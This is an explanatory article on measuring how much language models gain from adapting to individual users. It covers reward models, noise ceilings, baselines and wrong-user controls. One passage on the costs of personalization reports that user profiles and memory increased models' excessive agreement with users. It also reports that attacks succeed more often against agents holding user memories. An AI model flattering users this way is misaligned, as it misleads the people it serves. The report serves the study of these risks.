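# Measuring the Personalization Gain of Language Models Adapted to Individual Users

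## What a personalization gain is and how it is measured

Developers usually tune large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to suit people in general. Annotators compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, and the developer pools these choices and trains the model to make the preferred kind of response more likely. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu et al., 2025) points out that this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), typically assumes that all users want much the same thing. Users often want different things, and if one prefers two sentences without caveats while another cares most about the caveats, a model tuned to their pooled choices may suit neither.

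Per-user adaptation is any change to a model's behavior for one person. The personalization gain is the adapted model's improvement over a non-personalized baseline on some metric, and a reported gain has no definite meaning unless both the baseline and the metric are stated. The term can also mislead. For example, *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark of safety for students, uses it for the ratio of two safety scores, one with the student's profile in the prompt and one without. This ratio does not measure whether students liked the answers more.

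### Ways to adapt a model to one user

*A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal using a reward function r(x, y, u), which measures how well response y to prompt x satisfies user u. Each user should get the model whose responses have the highest expected reward for that user. Methods differ mainly in whether information about the user enters through the weights, the scoring of the output, or the prompt.

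Per-user fine-tuning stores information about the user in the model's weights. A full copy of the model for every user would cost too much, so developers usually freeze the main model and train a small adapter for each person, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small matrices to the frozen weights. The training data are the user's own texts or recorded choices, which are usually few. Xie and colleagues note that training for groups of similar users is one way to address this shortage. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) instead trained a single model on prompts that include a written description of the user, so one set of weights can serve anyone who supplies a description.

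A reward model is a separate model that scores a response to predict how much people like it. A shared reward model learns from the pooled preferences of all users, while a per-user reward model gives scores that depend on which user is judging. Dong and colleagues compared several ways to build a per-user reward model. The simplest is to train a separate reward model on each user's data. Another is to keep one model and add the user's ID to the prompt. A third is to learn a vector for each user while still fitting the pooled choices, so that predictions for users with little data also draw on other users' data. The vector method had the highest accuracy on all three of their datasets, up to 6% higher than separate models.

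A reward model writes nothing itself, so it needs some way to influence the text. One way is guided decoding. An LLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for each candidate. In the version that Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested, the program takes the most probable tokens at each step and keeps the one with the highest value of

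log π(token) + λ · r(token)

where π is the LLM's own probability, r is the reward model's score for that token in its context, and λ sets how hard the reward pulls. At λ = 0 the user has no influence at all.

Best-of-N selection leaves the writing alone. The LLM produces N complete responses and the per-user reward model picks the one with the highest score. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, worked out what this can achieve. Even with a perfect selector, the improvement over a single draw grows no faster than the square root of ln N, so going from 5 candidates to 30 raises the ceiling on that improvement by about 45%, for six times the computing. With an imperfect selector the improvement shrinks roughly in proportion to the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true quality of the responses. At zero correlation best-of-N is a random draw, and below zero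 extra candidates make the result worse. This is a practical problem. When Zhang and He trained a separate reward model for each user on a review-writing task, the correlation fell below 0.1 for a quarter of the users. The shared reward model had no such users. (Their stand-in for true quality was word overlap with what the user had actually written.)

Putting information about the user in the prompt requires no training. The prompt can hold examples of what the user wrote or chose, passages retrieved from the user's history, or a written profile of the user's traits and preferences. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) also test routing, in which a small classifier guesses one style preference from the user's past prompts and the system adds an instruction such as "be persuasive".

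How well prompting works seems to depend on the size of the LLM. Rezk and colleagues had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the titles the researchers had chosen. With a 7-billion-parameter model, adding retrieved examples to the prompt gave a word-overlap score (ROUGE-1) of 48.9, against 46.0 for the best reward-guided method and 45.5 for no personalization. With a half-billion-parameter model, adding examples gave a slightly lower score than no personalization, 40.0 against 40.3. Spohn and colleagues also found that retrieving the records of similar users helped a 27-billion-parameter model a little but did not help an 8-billion-parameter one.

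### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Many of these methods learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one a given user preferred. To get from such choices to a numerical reward, researchers usually rely on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

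The sigmoid turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%.

Suppose Ana's reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts that Ana picks A about 69% of the time. Ben's reward model gives A 0.1 and B 1.1, a difference of −1.0, so the predicted chance that he picks A is 27%. If their choices are pooled in equal numbers, A wins 48% of the time, and a shared reward model that fits the pool exactly gives a difference of about −0.08. It scores the two responses almost equally, although both people have a fairly clear preference, and its slightly higher score for B matches Ben's preference but not Ana's.

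Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model gives Ana a 0.69 probability of picking A over B, the pair adds −ln 0.69 = 0.37 to the loss when she picked A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 when she picked B.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both of Ana's scores doesn't change the result. A reward of 3.1 therefore has no meaning on its own, and Ana's 1.2 for response A can't be compared with Ben's 1.1 for response B. The formula also assumes that people choose somewhat inconsistently. Ana picks B 31% of the time, so even a model with exactly the right scores predicts her choice on this pair correctly only 69% of the time.

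### Four metrics

Held-out accuracy is the share of a user's preference pairs, unseen in training, on which the model picks the response the user preferred. A per-user reward score is the number a per-user reward model gives to a generated response. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the personalized response to the baseline's response. Judged fit to a stated profile is a judge's rating of how well a response suits a written description of the user. For win rates and judged fit, the judge can be a person or a language model, called an LLM judge.

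| Metric | What it tests | Who judges | What counts as no gain | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | A reward model (or another model that ranks responses) | The user, through choices already on record | The shared reward model's accuracy on the same pairs | Several preference pairs per user, some kept out of training |
| Per-user reward score | Generated text | A per-user reward model | A reward difference of zero between adapted and baseline responses | Prompts and a trained per-user reward model |
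| Win rate | Generated text | A person, an LLM judge or a reward model | 50%, with ties split or dropped | Prompts, a response from each model, and a judge who knows something about the user |
| Judged fit to a stated profile | Generated text | A person or an LLM judge who reads the profile | The rating that the baseline's response gets from the same judge | Prompts and a written profile |

Unlike the other measures, held-out accuracy involves no generated text, so a difference in accuracy may not show up in what a model writes. Rezk and colleagues found reward models that differed by 20 points in accuracy but led to nearly identical output when used to guide an LLM.

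A personalized reward model shows a gain in accuracy only if it beats the shared model, so scoring above the 50% expected from random guessing is not enough. On PRISM, a dataset of choices by more than a thousand real people, Rezk and colleagues tested seven personalized reward models on users who had no part in the main training. Five scored above 50%, with accuracies from 56.5% to 62.7%, but the shared reward model reached 64.5%, so none of the seven showed a gain.

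Spohn and colleagues built a benchmark with a provable no-gain point for reward scores and win rates. They invent users with style traits, such as enthusiasm, and randomly draw which kind of response each trait goes with, using a new draw for each run. Each style is therefore equally likely to be rewarded or penalized in a given draw. Whatever styles the LLM judge favors, a model that ignores the user has an expected reward of exactly zero and a win rate of 50%. In their runs, the non-personalized models came close to a 50% win rate, with 1.01 and 1.04 wins per loss. Routing on the larger model reached 1.79 wins per loss, or wins for 64% of users, excluding ties. This design requires synthetic users, and an LLM wrote their conversation histories.

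Ratings can also have a built-in neutral point. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) showed annotators a generic and a personalized response side by side and asked for a preference on a five-point scale, where 3 means neither. This is partly a win rate and partly a rating, and Balepur and colleagues likewise score fit to a persona as wins, ties and losses. The two metrics overlap in practice. To interpret a result, a reader needs to know what question the judge answered and whether the judge saw a profile.

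The data requirements rule out some datasets. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models rank a chosen response above a rejected one, but it has only one prompt per user and by default leaves the user's profile out of the reward model's input. It can show how existing reward models handle varied users, but it lacks the data to fit a model to any one of them. Averages can also hide who benefits, so *P-GenRM* (2026) adds a metric that averages the accuracy of each persona group, giving small and large groups equal weight.

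### Noisy, gameable and inflated numbers

A metric is noisy if it varies by chance. The new users that Rezk and colleagues took from PRISM have about 14 or 15 preference pairs each. If a model's true accuracy for one such user is 65%, a test on 15 pairs has a standard error of about 12 points, so the model could easily score 53% or 77%. Human judgment adds more variation. The three annotators who rated responses for Zhang and colleagues agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

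A metric is gameable if someone can raise it without serving the user. Spohn and colleagues told an LLM to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about any user. An LLM judge that also had no user information raised the LLM's personalization score from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10 but lowered its overall quality score from 8.06 to 6.46. When the judge had a persona to check against, the personalization scores were much lower but still more than doubled, from 0.81 to 1.78.

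An inflated metric is too high on average. Zhang and colleagues had people and five LLM judges rate the same personalized responses. The people rated 54.6% of the responses no better than the generic version, and every LLM judge gave higher ratings than the people did. The human annotators were standing in for the users, who never saw the responses, so their ratings aren't definitive either. But there is no obvious reason to expect LLM judges to predict a stranger's preferences better than people do.

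These faults need different remedies. More data reduces noise but not inflation. If a metric inflates two methods' scores by the same amount, it may still rank them correctly, and subtracting the baseline's score removes the bias. Subtraction doesn't correct for gaming, which raises the score of whichever method exploits the judge. Circular evaluation, in which the reward model or profile that shaped a response also judges it, makes both gaming and inflation more likely.

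The size of a gain matters because people weigh it against the harm the adaptation does. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, grants that personalization brings filter bubbles and psychological manipulation but argues that these dangers are manageable. That defense works only if the benefit justifies the effort of managing them. Dong and colleagues measured declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning benchmarks after tuning reward models to individuals. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), attacks succeed more often, in most categories of harm, against agents that hold harmless memories of a user than against the same agents without memory. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that profiles and memory worsened excessive agreement with the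 user by 61.7% on average across 13 models. Personalization can also improve safety. In *CASTLE*, student profiles raised the safety scores of all six models compared on this point. When there is a loss, though, an inflated gain makes it look smaller relative to the benefit. If safety falls by 5 points and the claimed gain is 10, the safety loss per point of gain is 0.5; if the true gain is 2, it is 2.5.

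## How much gain a dataset can show

A dataset limits the personalization gain that any method can show on it. The gain is small when all users want the same response, because a shared model already serves them, or when each user's choices are close to random, because no model can predict them. A developer can estimate both limits before training any per-user models.

Dong and colleagues call the gap between two bounds the room for personalization. The lower bound is the accuracy of a shared reward model on the users' preference pairs, and the upper bound depends on how consistently users repeat their own choices. They describe the bounds in words but never calculate the gap, which would require converting consistency into an accuracy.

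### The noise ceiling

Ana, the invented user in the Bradley–Terry example, picks her less preferred response 31% of the time, so no model can predict her choice on that pair with more than 69% accuracy. In general, if a user picks the less preferred response with probability e, no model's accuracy can exceed 1 − e, a limit called the noise ceiling.

Nobody can observe e directly, but a researcher can ask the same question twice and see whether the answers agree. They agree if the user picks the preferred response both times, which has probability (1 − e)², or the other response both times, which has probability e²:

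agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

noise ceiling = 1 − e = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For example, if users repeat 82% of their choices, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8, so e is 0.10 and the ceiling is 90%. If a shared model scores 70% on the same pairs, personalization can add at most 20 points.

This calculation assumes that e is the same for every pair, which is unrealistic because some choices are easy and others are close. Suppose a user has a firm preference on 64% of pairs and flips a coin on the other 36%. Agreement is again 82% (64% plus half of 36%), but the ceiling is only 82%, because no model can predict more than half of the coin flips on average. Other mixtures of firm and uncertain choices fall between these two cases. An agreement rate of 82% therefore implies a ceiling between 82% and 90%, which leaves 12 to 20 points of room in the example.

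The formula also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. Users who remember what they chose may choose it again, which would make the ceiling look too high. Memory for these choices seems weak, though. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. In 200 trials the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and participants missed the swap 91% of the time.

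A third problem is that a changed answer isn't always an error. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people reassessed their own conversations with LLMs over two weeks, and some revised their ratings after running the code or cooking the recipe the LLM had suggested. The formula would count these revisions as noise, although the second ratings are arguably better.

### Disagreement between users

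Dong and colleagues measured disagreement in three datasets. P-SOUPS is synthetic. Its creators defined opposite preferences on three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style) and prompted a model to write responses that fit different combinations of them. Reddit TL;DR contains real people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, and Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had labeled the most. Personal-LLM simulates eight users with existing reward models, and each user's preferred response is the one that its reward model scores higher.

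| Dataset | Samples | Users | Contested pairs | Highly contested pairs | Majority-vote accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 53,000 | 6, synthetic | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | 1 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 179,000 | 5, real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | Unknown |
| Personal-LLM | 333,000 | 8, synthetic | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | 1 |

A pair is contested if any user disagrees with the others, and highly contested if at least 30% of users go against the majority. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of pairs on which the majority's choice matches a given user's, and the table gives the lowest and highest values across users. On P-SOUPS, the majority's choice matches any user's barely more often than a coin flip would. On Personal-LLM, most pairs are contested, but usually by only one or two of the eight users. Even so, the majority's choice matches one user's only 33% of the time, so a shared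 model that always picked it would do worse for that user than random guessing.

The synthetic users increase the possible gain. They never contradict themselves, so the noise ceiling is 100%, and in P-SOUPS they disagree by design, which keeps a shared model's accuracy near 50%. The possible gain is then about 50 points, the most that a choice between two responses allows when the shared model does no worse than chance. The possible gain is probably much smaller with real users. Dong and colleagues think that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, but they base this on reliability coefficients for surveys, which measure something different from repeat agreement. Their table has a question mark for TL;DR because nobody asked the annotators to judge the same pair twice.

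Other benchmarks also build in disagreement. UF-P groups its users by the quality they put first, such as honesty or helpfulness. *CoPL* (2025) expands it to 10,000 users, divided evenly among the groups. Real users may not divide evenly, and if most of them wanted the same thing, a shared model would do better and personalization would have less to gain.

Noise alone can produce a lot of disagreement, so a high share of contested pairs isn't enough to show that tastes differ. If five annotators have identical tastes and each picks the wrong response 10% of the time, all five agree on only 59% of pairs. The other 41% are contested, not far below the 49% on TL;DR. A slightly more realistic version matches the TL;DR figures. If 58% of pairs are close calls on which each annotator has a 32% chance of picking the wrong response, and the rest are clear, then 49% are contested and 27% are highly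 contested. This assumes that all five annotators judged every pair. The TL;DR annotators may still have had different tastes, but the disagreement figures are also consistent with identical tastes. Repeat judgments from the same people would help to separate noise from differences in taste.

Agreement between people is also a poor substitute for the noise ceiling, because a model can match people's choices more often than they match each other's. *DMoERM* (2024) gives a usual range of 60–75% for agreement in labeled preference data. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of responses, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels. However, if 80% of experts prefer response A, two experts chosen at random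 agree 68% of the time, while a model that always picks A matches a random expert 80% of the time. Agreement between people does not limit a per-user model either, because it can be right about two people who disagree.

### Gains on the three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on these datasets. The table shows average accuracy at the largest training size for each dataset.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Reddit TL;DR |
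|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Shared reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| LLM with the user's past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| User ID added to the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Separate reward model for each user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Group preference optimization (GPO) | 51% | 81% | 59% |
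| Learned vector for each user, plus pooled choices | 86% | 88% | 68% |

VPL compresses a user's choices into a hidden variable that the reward model uses. GPO adds a small module to an LLM and trains the module to predict preferences from a few examples.

The learned vector beat the shared model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. With a ceiling of 100% on the synthetic datasets, the shared model left room for improvement of 51 points on P-SOUPS and 26 on Personal-LLM, so the vector achieved roughly three quarters of the possible gain on P-SOUPS and half on Personal-LLM. The room on TL;DR is unknown. Dong and colleagues conclude that gains strongly correlate with the room for personalization. The order of the results fits that claim, but there are only three datasets, and the smallest gain came from the only one with real people, which also covers just one narrow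 task. So it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from annotators having similar tastes, annotators being inconsistent or the task itself.

Dong and colleagues report in their abstract that methods can differ by 36% when users strongly disagree. That condition holds in P-SOUPS, which was designed to include such disagreement. On TL;DR, only one of the six personalized methods beat the shared model, by 4 points, and it beat the pre-trained reward model, which had never seen the dataset, by 3.

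A dataset with a lot of room for personalization doesn't guarantee a large gain. On P-SOUPS, adding the user ID and using GPO both stayed at about 50%. The learned vector needed a lot of data. With 1,000 training samples, it beat the shared model by only 5 points on P-SOUPS and 6 on Personal-LLM, and it was 2 points worse on TL;DR. Real users rarely supply even 1,000 preference pairs, so their gain may be far below what the dataset allows.

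The room for improvement also differs between users. On Personal-LLM, the shared model's accuracy ranged from 35% to 86% across users, leaving between 14 and 65 points to gain. For the user at 35%, a separate reward model reached 71% and the learned vector reached 57%. For the user at 86%, the learned vector gave no improvement.

The lower bound depends on how good the shared model is. On TL;DR, the trained shared model scored 64%, while the majority's choice matched individual annotators 81–87% of the time. The 81–87% is probably a little too high, because an annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. Even so, much of the gap between 64% and any plausible ceiling seems to come from the shared model not having learned what most annotators want. A better shared model could close that part without knowing anything about individuals. Estimates of the room for gain should therefore use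 the strongest shared model available, since a weak one makes the room look larger.

### How often people repeat their own choices

Very few studies have asked people to repeat preference judgments on LLM responses. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues) reviewed language processing research and found that it rarely reports how well annotators agree with themselves.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. Participants compared two responses to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their stored memories and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

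| First answer | Same response preferred again | Agreement | Implied noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 59–71% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 74–85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 68–80% |

The last column applies the reasoning above, with the agreement rate itself as the low end and a high end that assumes the same error rate on every pair. With only 75 pairs, the overall agreement rate has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which puts the high end of the ceiling anywhere from 69% to 88%. The margin is wider in practice because the pairs came from ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", and doing so on the second visit counted as disagreement, which lowers the rate somewhat. On the other hand, an LLM had selected the pairs with the most substantial differences, and people may be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

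Even a rough ceiling changes how to interpret an accuracy figure. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of choices correctly on the "much better" pairs alone. The implied ceiling leaves room for an improvement of between 1 and 12 points, rather than the 27 points that would remain if perfect accuracy were possible.

The other evidence is more limited or less direct. Weeks after judging a conversation for *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in LLMs, one participant tried to reproduce their judgments and matched 60% of their pairwise choices. The same person averaged 63.6% when predicting the choices of people in six other conversations. This is only one person, but it is a little odd that they predicted other people's choices about as well as they reproduced their own.

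Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, where people score responses on a scale that runs to 100. In 136 of 683 cases, the same annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to nearly identical exchanges. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. These figures can't be converted into a ceiling on the gain PRISM can show, because a 15-point shift need not reverse a choice between two responses. However, the exchange was exactly the same in 44 of the inconsistent cases, and Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of those as having content that gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. There is nothing to personalize on pairs like these, even if the recorded scores differ widely between users.

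An older machine translation experiment gives a somewhat higher figure. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had 14 people compare 400 pairs of translations and repeated 100 of the pairs. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, raters averaged 0.51 with themselves and 0.24 with each other. If the two translations won equally often, 0.51 would correspond to about 75% repeat agreement and a ceiling of at most 86%. These percentages are approximate because raters could also choose "no preference". Self-agreement varied widely between raters (standard deviation 0.21). Keeping only the five most self-consistent raters raised agreement between raters from 0.24 to 0.39, so some of the apparent disagreement between people came from raters who were inconsistent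 with themselves.

Questions that depend less on taste may get steadier answers. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw 24 pairs again in reverse order, they gave 16 the same overall rating and never changed a rating by more than one point.

Developers can't safely apply any of these rates to another dataset, so they have to collect repeat judgments to estimate its ceiling. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items to limit the extra work. Estimating the agreement rate to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 230 repeated pairs if agreement is near 82% and 330 if it is near 68%. Few users will answer that many questions twice, so the repeats have to come from many people. They give an average ceiling for the group, and any one user's ceiling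 may be well above or below it.

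## Choosing the baseline and the wrong-user control

The noise ceiling limits how much a per-user model can gain on a dataset. The gain a study reports also depends on the baseline, because the same model can beat one baseline by 10 points and another by 3. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) reports that some studies find personalized methods better than non-personalized ones, while others find the non-personalized ones as good or better. Different baselines probably explain part of the disagreement.

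### A ladder of comparisons

Suppose a developer fits a model to Ana's past choices, and it picks the response she preferred on 70% of her held-out pairs. The table compares this model with four others on the same pairs, using invented numbers.

| Model | Held-out accuracy | Lead of Ana's model |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 60% | 10 points |
| Ben's model | 62% | 8 points |
| Untouched model with Ana's examples in the prompt | 66% | 4 points |
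| Shared model trained on everyone's pooled choices | 67% | 3 points |
| Ana's model | 70% | – |

A developer who compares Ana's model with the untouched one can report a gain of 10 points. But the shared model achieves 7 of those points without any knowledge of Ana in particular, so the total gain has two parts:

total gain = (shared − untouched) + (own − shared)

10 = 7 + 3

The 7 points come from adapting to the population, and the 3 points are specific to Ana. The developer needs to keep a separate model for her only to get those 3 points, so only they can justify its cost and risk.

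The population part can be large because users resemble each other. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) examined LoRA adapters fitted separately to different users and found that 32 directions learned from one group of users accounted for 54–68% of the squared size of the weight changes in other users' adapters, compared with 0.78% for random directions. Much of what each adapter learned therefore seems not to have been specific to its user, although the largest weight changes aren't necessarily the ones that improve accuracy.

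Scoring Ana with Ben's model is a wrong-user control. The accuracy falls by 8 points, which is more than the 3 points specific to Ana, because Ben's tastes make the predictions worse than the shared model's:

own − other = (own − shared) + (shared − other)

8 = 3 + 5

If Ben's tastes differed more from Ana's, the 5 would be higher and the drop would look more impressive, but Ana's model would be no better.

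The prompt with Ana's examples uses her data, so it can't serve as the non-personalized baseline. It shows whether training a model for Ana works better than pasting her examples into a prompt, which requires no training.

The user-specific part is usually the smallest of these differences, so it is the hardest to measure. Detecting a 3-point gain takes about eleven times as many preference pairs as detecting a 10-point gain, other things being equal.

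### Swapping in the wrong user

If a model does as well on Ana's test examples with Ben's history as with her own, it isn't using anything specific to Ana. But a drop in accuracy with Ben's history doesn't prove that the model uses something specific to Ana, since Ben's history may only have misled it.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, measured how much this matters. Their model sorts news articles into 15 categories. It compresses six articles from the user's history into eight vectors and passes these to a frozen 3-billion-parameter LLM. They tested it on 1,605 articles from 323 users with different histories.

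| History the model received | Accuracy | Lead of the user's own history |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Articles from other users, matched on category and text | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 points |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| None, in the model trained with histories | 74.5% | 4.8 points |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

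Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowers performance by 10.1 points, but the gain over a model trained without histories is only 2.3 points. Most of the drop comes from the harm done by the wrong history. Removing the history only at test time also overstates the gain, at 4.8 points, because a model trained with histories does worse without one than a model trained without them.

A random user usually writes about different topics. When Romanova and colleagues gave the model only the category labels of the six articles, without the text, the gap between the user's own labels and a random user's was 8.7 points, or 86% of the full gap. So the swap mostly measures whether the history covers the right topics. That may still count as personalization, since a person's usual topics are facts about them that a product can use. But a developer who claims that the model has learned a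 user's tastes should choose a replacement user with similar topics, which reduces the drop to between 0.9 and 3.6 points in this study.

Almost all the test users' histories had appeared in training, so the model could have memorized something about them. Romanova and colleagues therefore trained on half the users and tested on both halves. Using a user's own history instead of a similar user's raised the score by 3.2 points for users in the training half and by 0.65 points for the others (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). Replacing the new users' histories with a random user's still lowered the score by 7.9 points. A study that ran only the random swap would report a large user-specific effect for new users, for whom the evidence is inconclusive.

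A model can also learn to use the wrong history. When each user's history was replaced throughout training with that of one similar user, accuracy reached 78.9%, nearly as high as with the right histories. Giving those models the users' own histories then lowered accuracy to 76.1%. The borrowed history may have identified the user without describing them.

Swapping parameters between users sometimes has almost no effect. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested several personalized reward models that choose the best of 64 candidate texts. Giving each user another user's fitted parameters changed word overlap with the user's real text by at most 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 1. Word overlap is a crude measure and could miss differences that a reader would notice, but this result gives no evidence that the per-user parameters had any effect.

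Researchers can apply the wrong-user control to the judge as well as the model. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator who knew nothing about the user preferred the response written without a profile in 62.5% of comparisons. The figure fell to 54.8%, still a majority, when the evaluator saw the user's true profile. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that shift, so by this measure, over half of the effect depended on the profile matching the user.

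*Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces a single record in a user's history with another user's record of similar content, and compares this with using random records and with swapping whole profiles. It does not claim to isolate the causal effect of a user's identity, because two people's records can differ in ways that the matching misses.

Some baselines that researchers call non-personalized also include mixed-up histories. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) uses two non-personalized baselines. One gives the LLM only the user's query, and the other adds items chosen at random from all users' histories. If irrelevant items distract an LLM, as a random user's history did in the news experiment, the gain will look larger against the second baseline than against the first.

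### Splitting the gain inside a reward model

A separately trained shared model may differ from a per-user model in ways unrelated to the user, such as its size or training method. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, avoid this problem by putting both parts in one reward model. For prompt x and response y, the reward for user u is

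r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

The term e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt and response. V contains a small number of directions in that 4,096-dimensional space. All users share V and the weights w̄, and δ_u is the difference between user u's weights and w̄.

If the only direction measured length, a shared weight of 0.2 would mean that people slightly prefer longer responses. If Ana's departure from that weight is +0.5, her total weight is 0.7 and she strongly prefers longer responses. If Ben's is −0.6, his total is −0.4 and he prefers shorter ones. LoRe, an earlier method, also gives users different weights on shared directions, but it doesn't allow negative weights, so it couldn't represent Ben's preference with this one direction.

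Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) fits all its parts jointly with the Bradley–Terry model, with separate penalties on the size of the shared and per-user parts. Setting every per-user part δ_u to zero after fitting leaves a shared reward model, and the user-specific gain is the full model's accuracy minus the shared model's.

Eldagla and colleagues first tested RBD on 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from people in five countries. These users had a median of 225 preference pairs each. The existing reward model was right on 64.0% of held-out pairs. RBD improved accuracy by about 0.030 (3 percentage points), whether it used 1 direction or 20. The per-user part contributed −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero, so the whole gain came from adapting to the population. The ± figure is the spread across random seeds and numbers of directions, and doesn't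 include the uncertainty from testing only 200 people.

Removing the penalty, which could have suppressed real individual differences, still gave a per-user contribution of −0.0012 ± 0.0024. Too little data per user could also have hidden these differences, but there was no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

RBD also beat LoRe by 6.2 points, after Eldagla and colleagues corrected a formatting error in LoRe's released code. This lead isn't evidence of better personalization, because although both methods fit weights to individual users, the user-specific part of RBD added nothing. LoRe had mostly memorized its training data, with 99.5% accuracy there and 61% on held-out pairs, while RBD scored 72.5% and 67%.

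A company would often have to adapt to a new user from only a few of that user's choices. To test this, Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared parts on 140 users, froze them, and then learned only δ_u for each of the other 60 from a limited number of pairs.

| Pairs from each new user | Shared part only | With the user's own part | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
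| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The existing reward model scored 63.8% on these users, so the shared part raised the score by almost 3 points for people it had never seen. Adapting to them individually didn't help at any size. With 5 pairs, the model probably fitted noise in the user's choices.

On PRISM, where the 1,029 users had a median of only 15 held-out pairs each, the shared part again beat the existing reward model, 63.3% to 59.0%. The per-user part again gave no reliable improvement, and a user's own direction did about as well as a randomly chosen user's. Rezk and colleagues similarly found that a shared reward model outscored seven personalized ones on PRISM.

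### Positive controls

A result of zero could mean that there was no effect or that the method couldn't detect one. Eldagla and colleagues ran two positive controls, in which they planted individual preferences and checked whether RBD recovered them.

The first experiment used 60 invented users, who each liked some qualities of a response and disliked others. All 60 judged responses from the same pool, so a model couldn't succeed by recognizing which response had been written for whom. At least two users had opposite preferences on 37% of distinct pairs. In one run, a single direction for everyone scored 52.2%, while each user's own direction scored 91.1%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction beat another user's by about 40 percentage points.

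The second control used real response pairs from PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues chose a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and added an artificial one that was positive for half of the invented groups and negative for the other half. Accuracy was 54% without an artificial preference and 83% when the artificial preference was half as large as the typical difference between two real responses, even though each user had only 15 pairs.

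These controls rule out the possibility that the method doesn't work at all or can't represent users with opposite tastes. They also show that 15 pairs per user can be enough when the preference is strong and consistent. They are much less informative about weak preferences, because the smallest nonzero strength in the results was half the size of a typical difference, which is a large signal. Real people also often contradict themselves, whereas the invented users made no mistakes and the experiment left out pairs on which they were nearly indifferent.

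Both controls also planted preferences as directions in the space that RBD searches. That space comes from the existing reward model, trained on pooled preferences, so it may have lost some of the details on which individuals differ. A single direction may not capture someone who likes long answers about cooking and short ones about code. Even among invented users, RBD matched only about half to their own planted direction.

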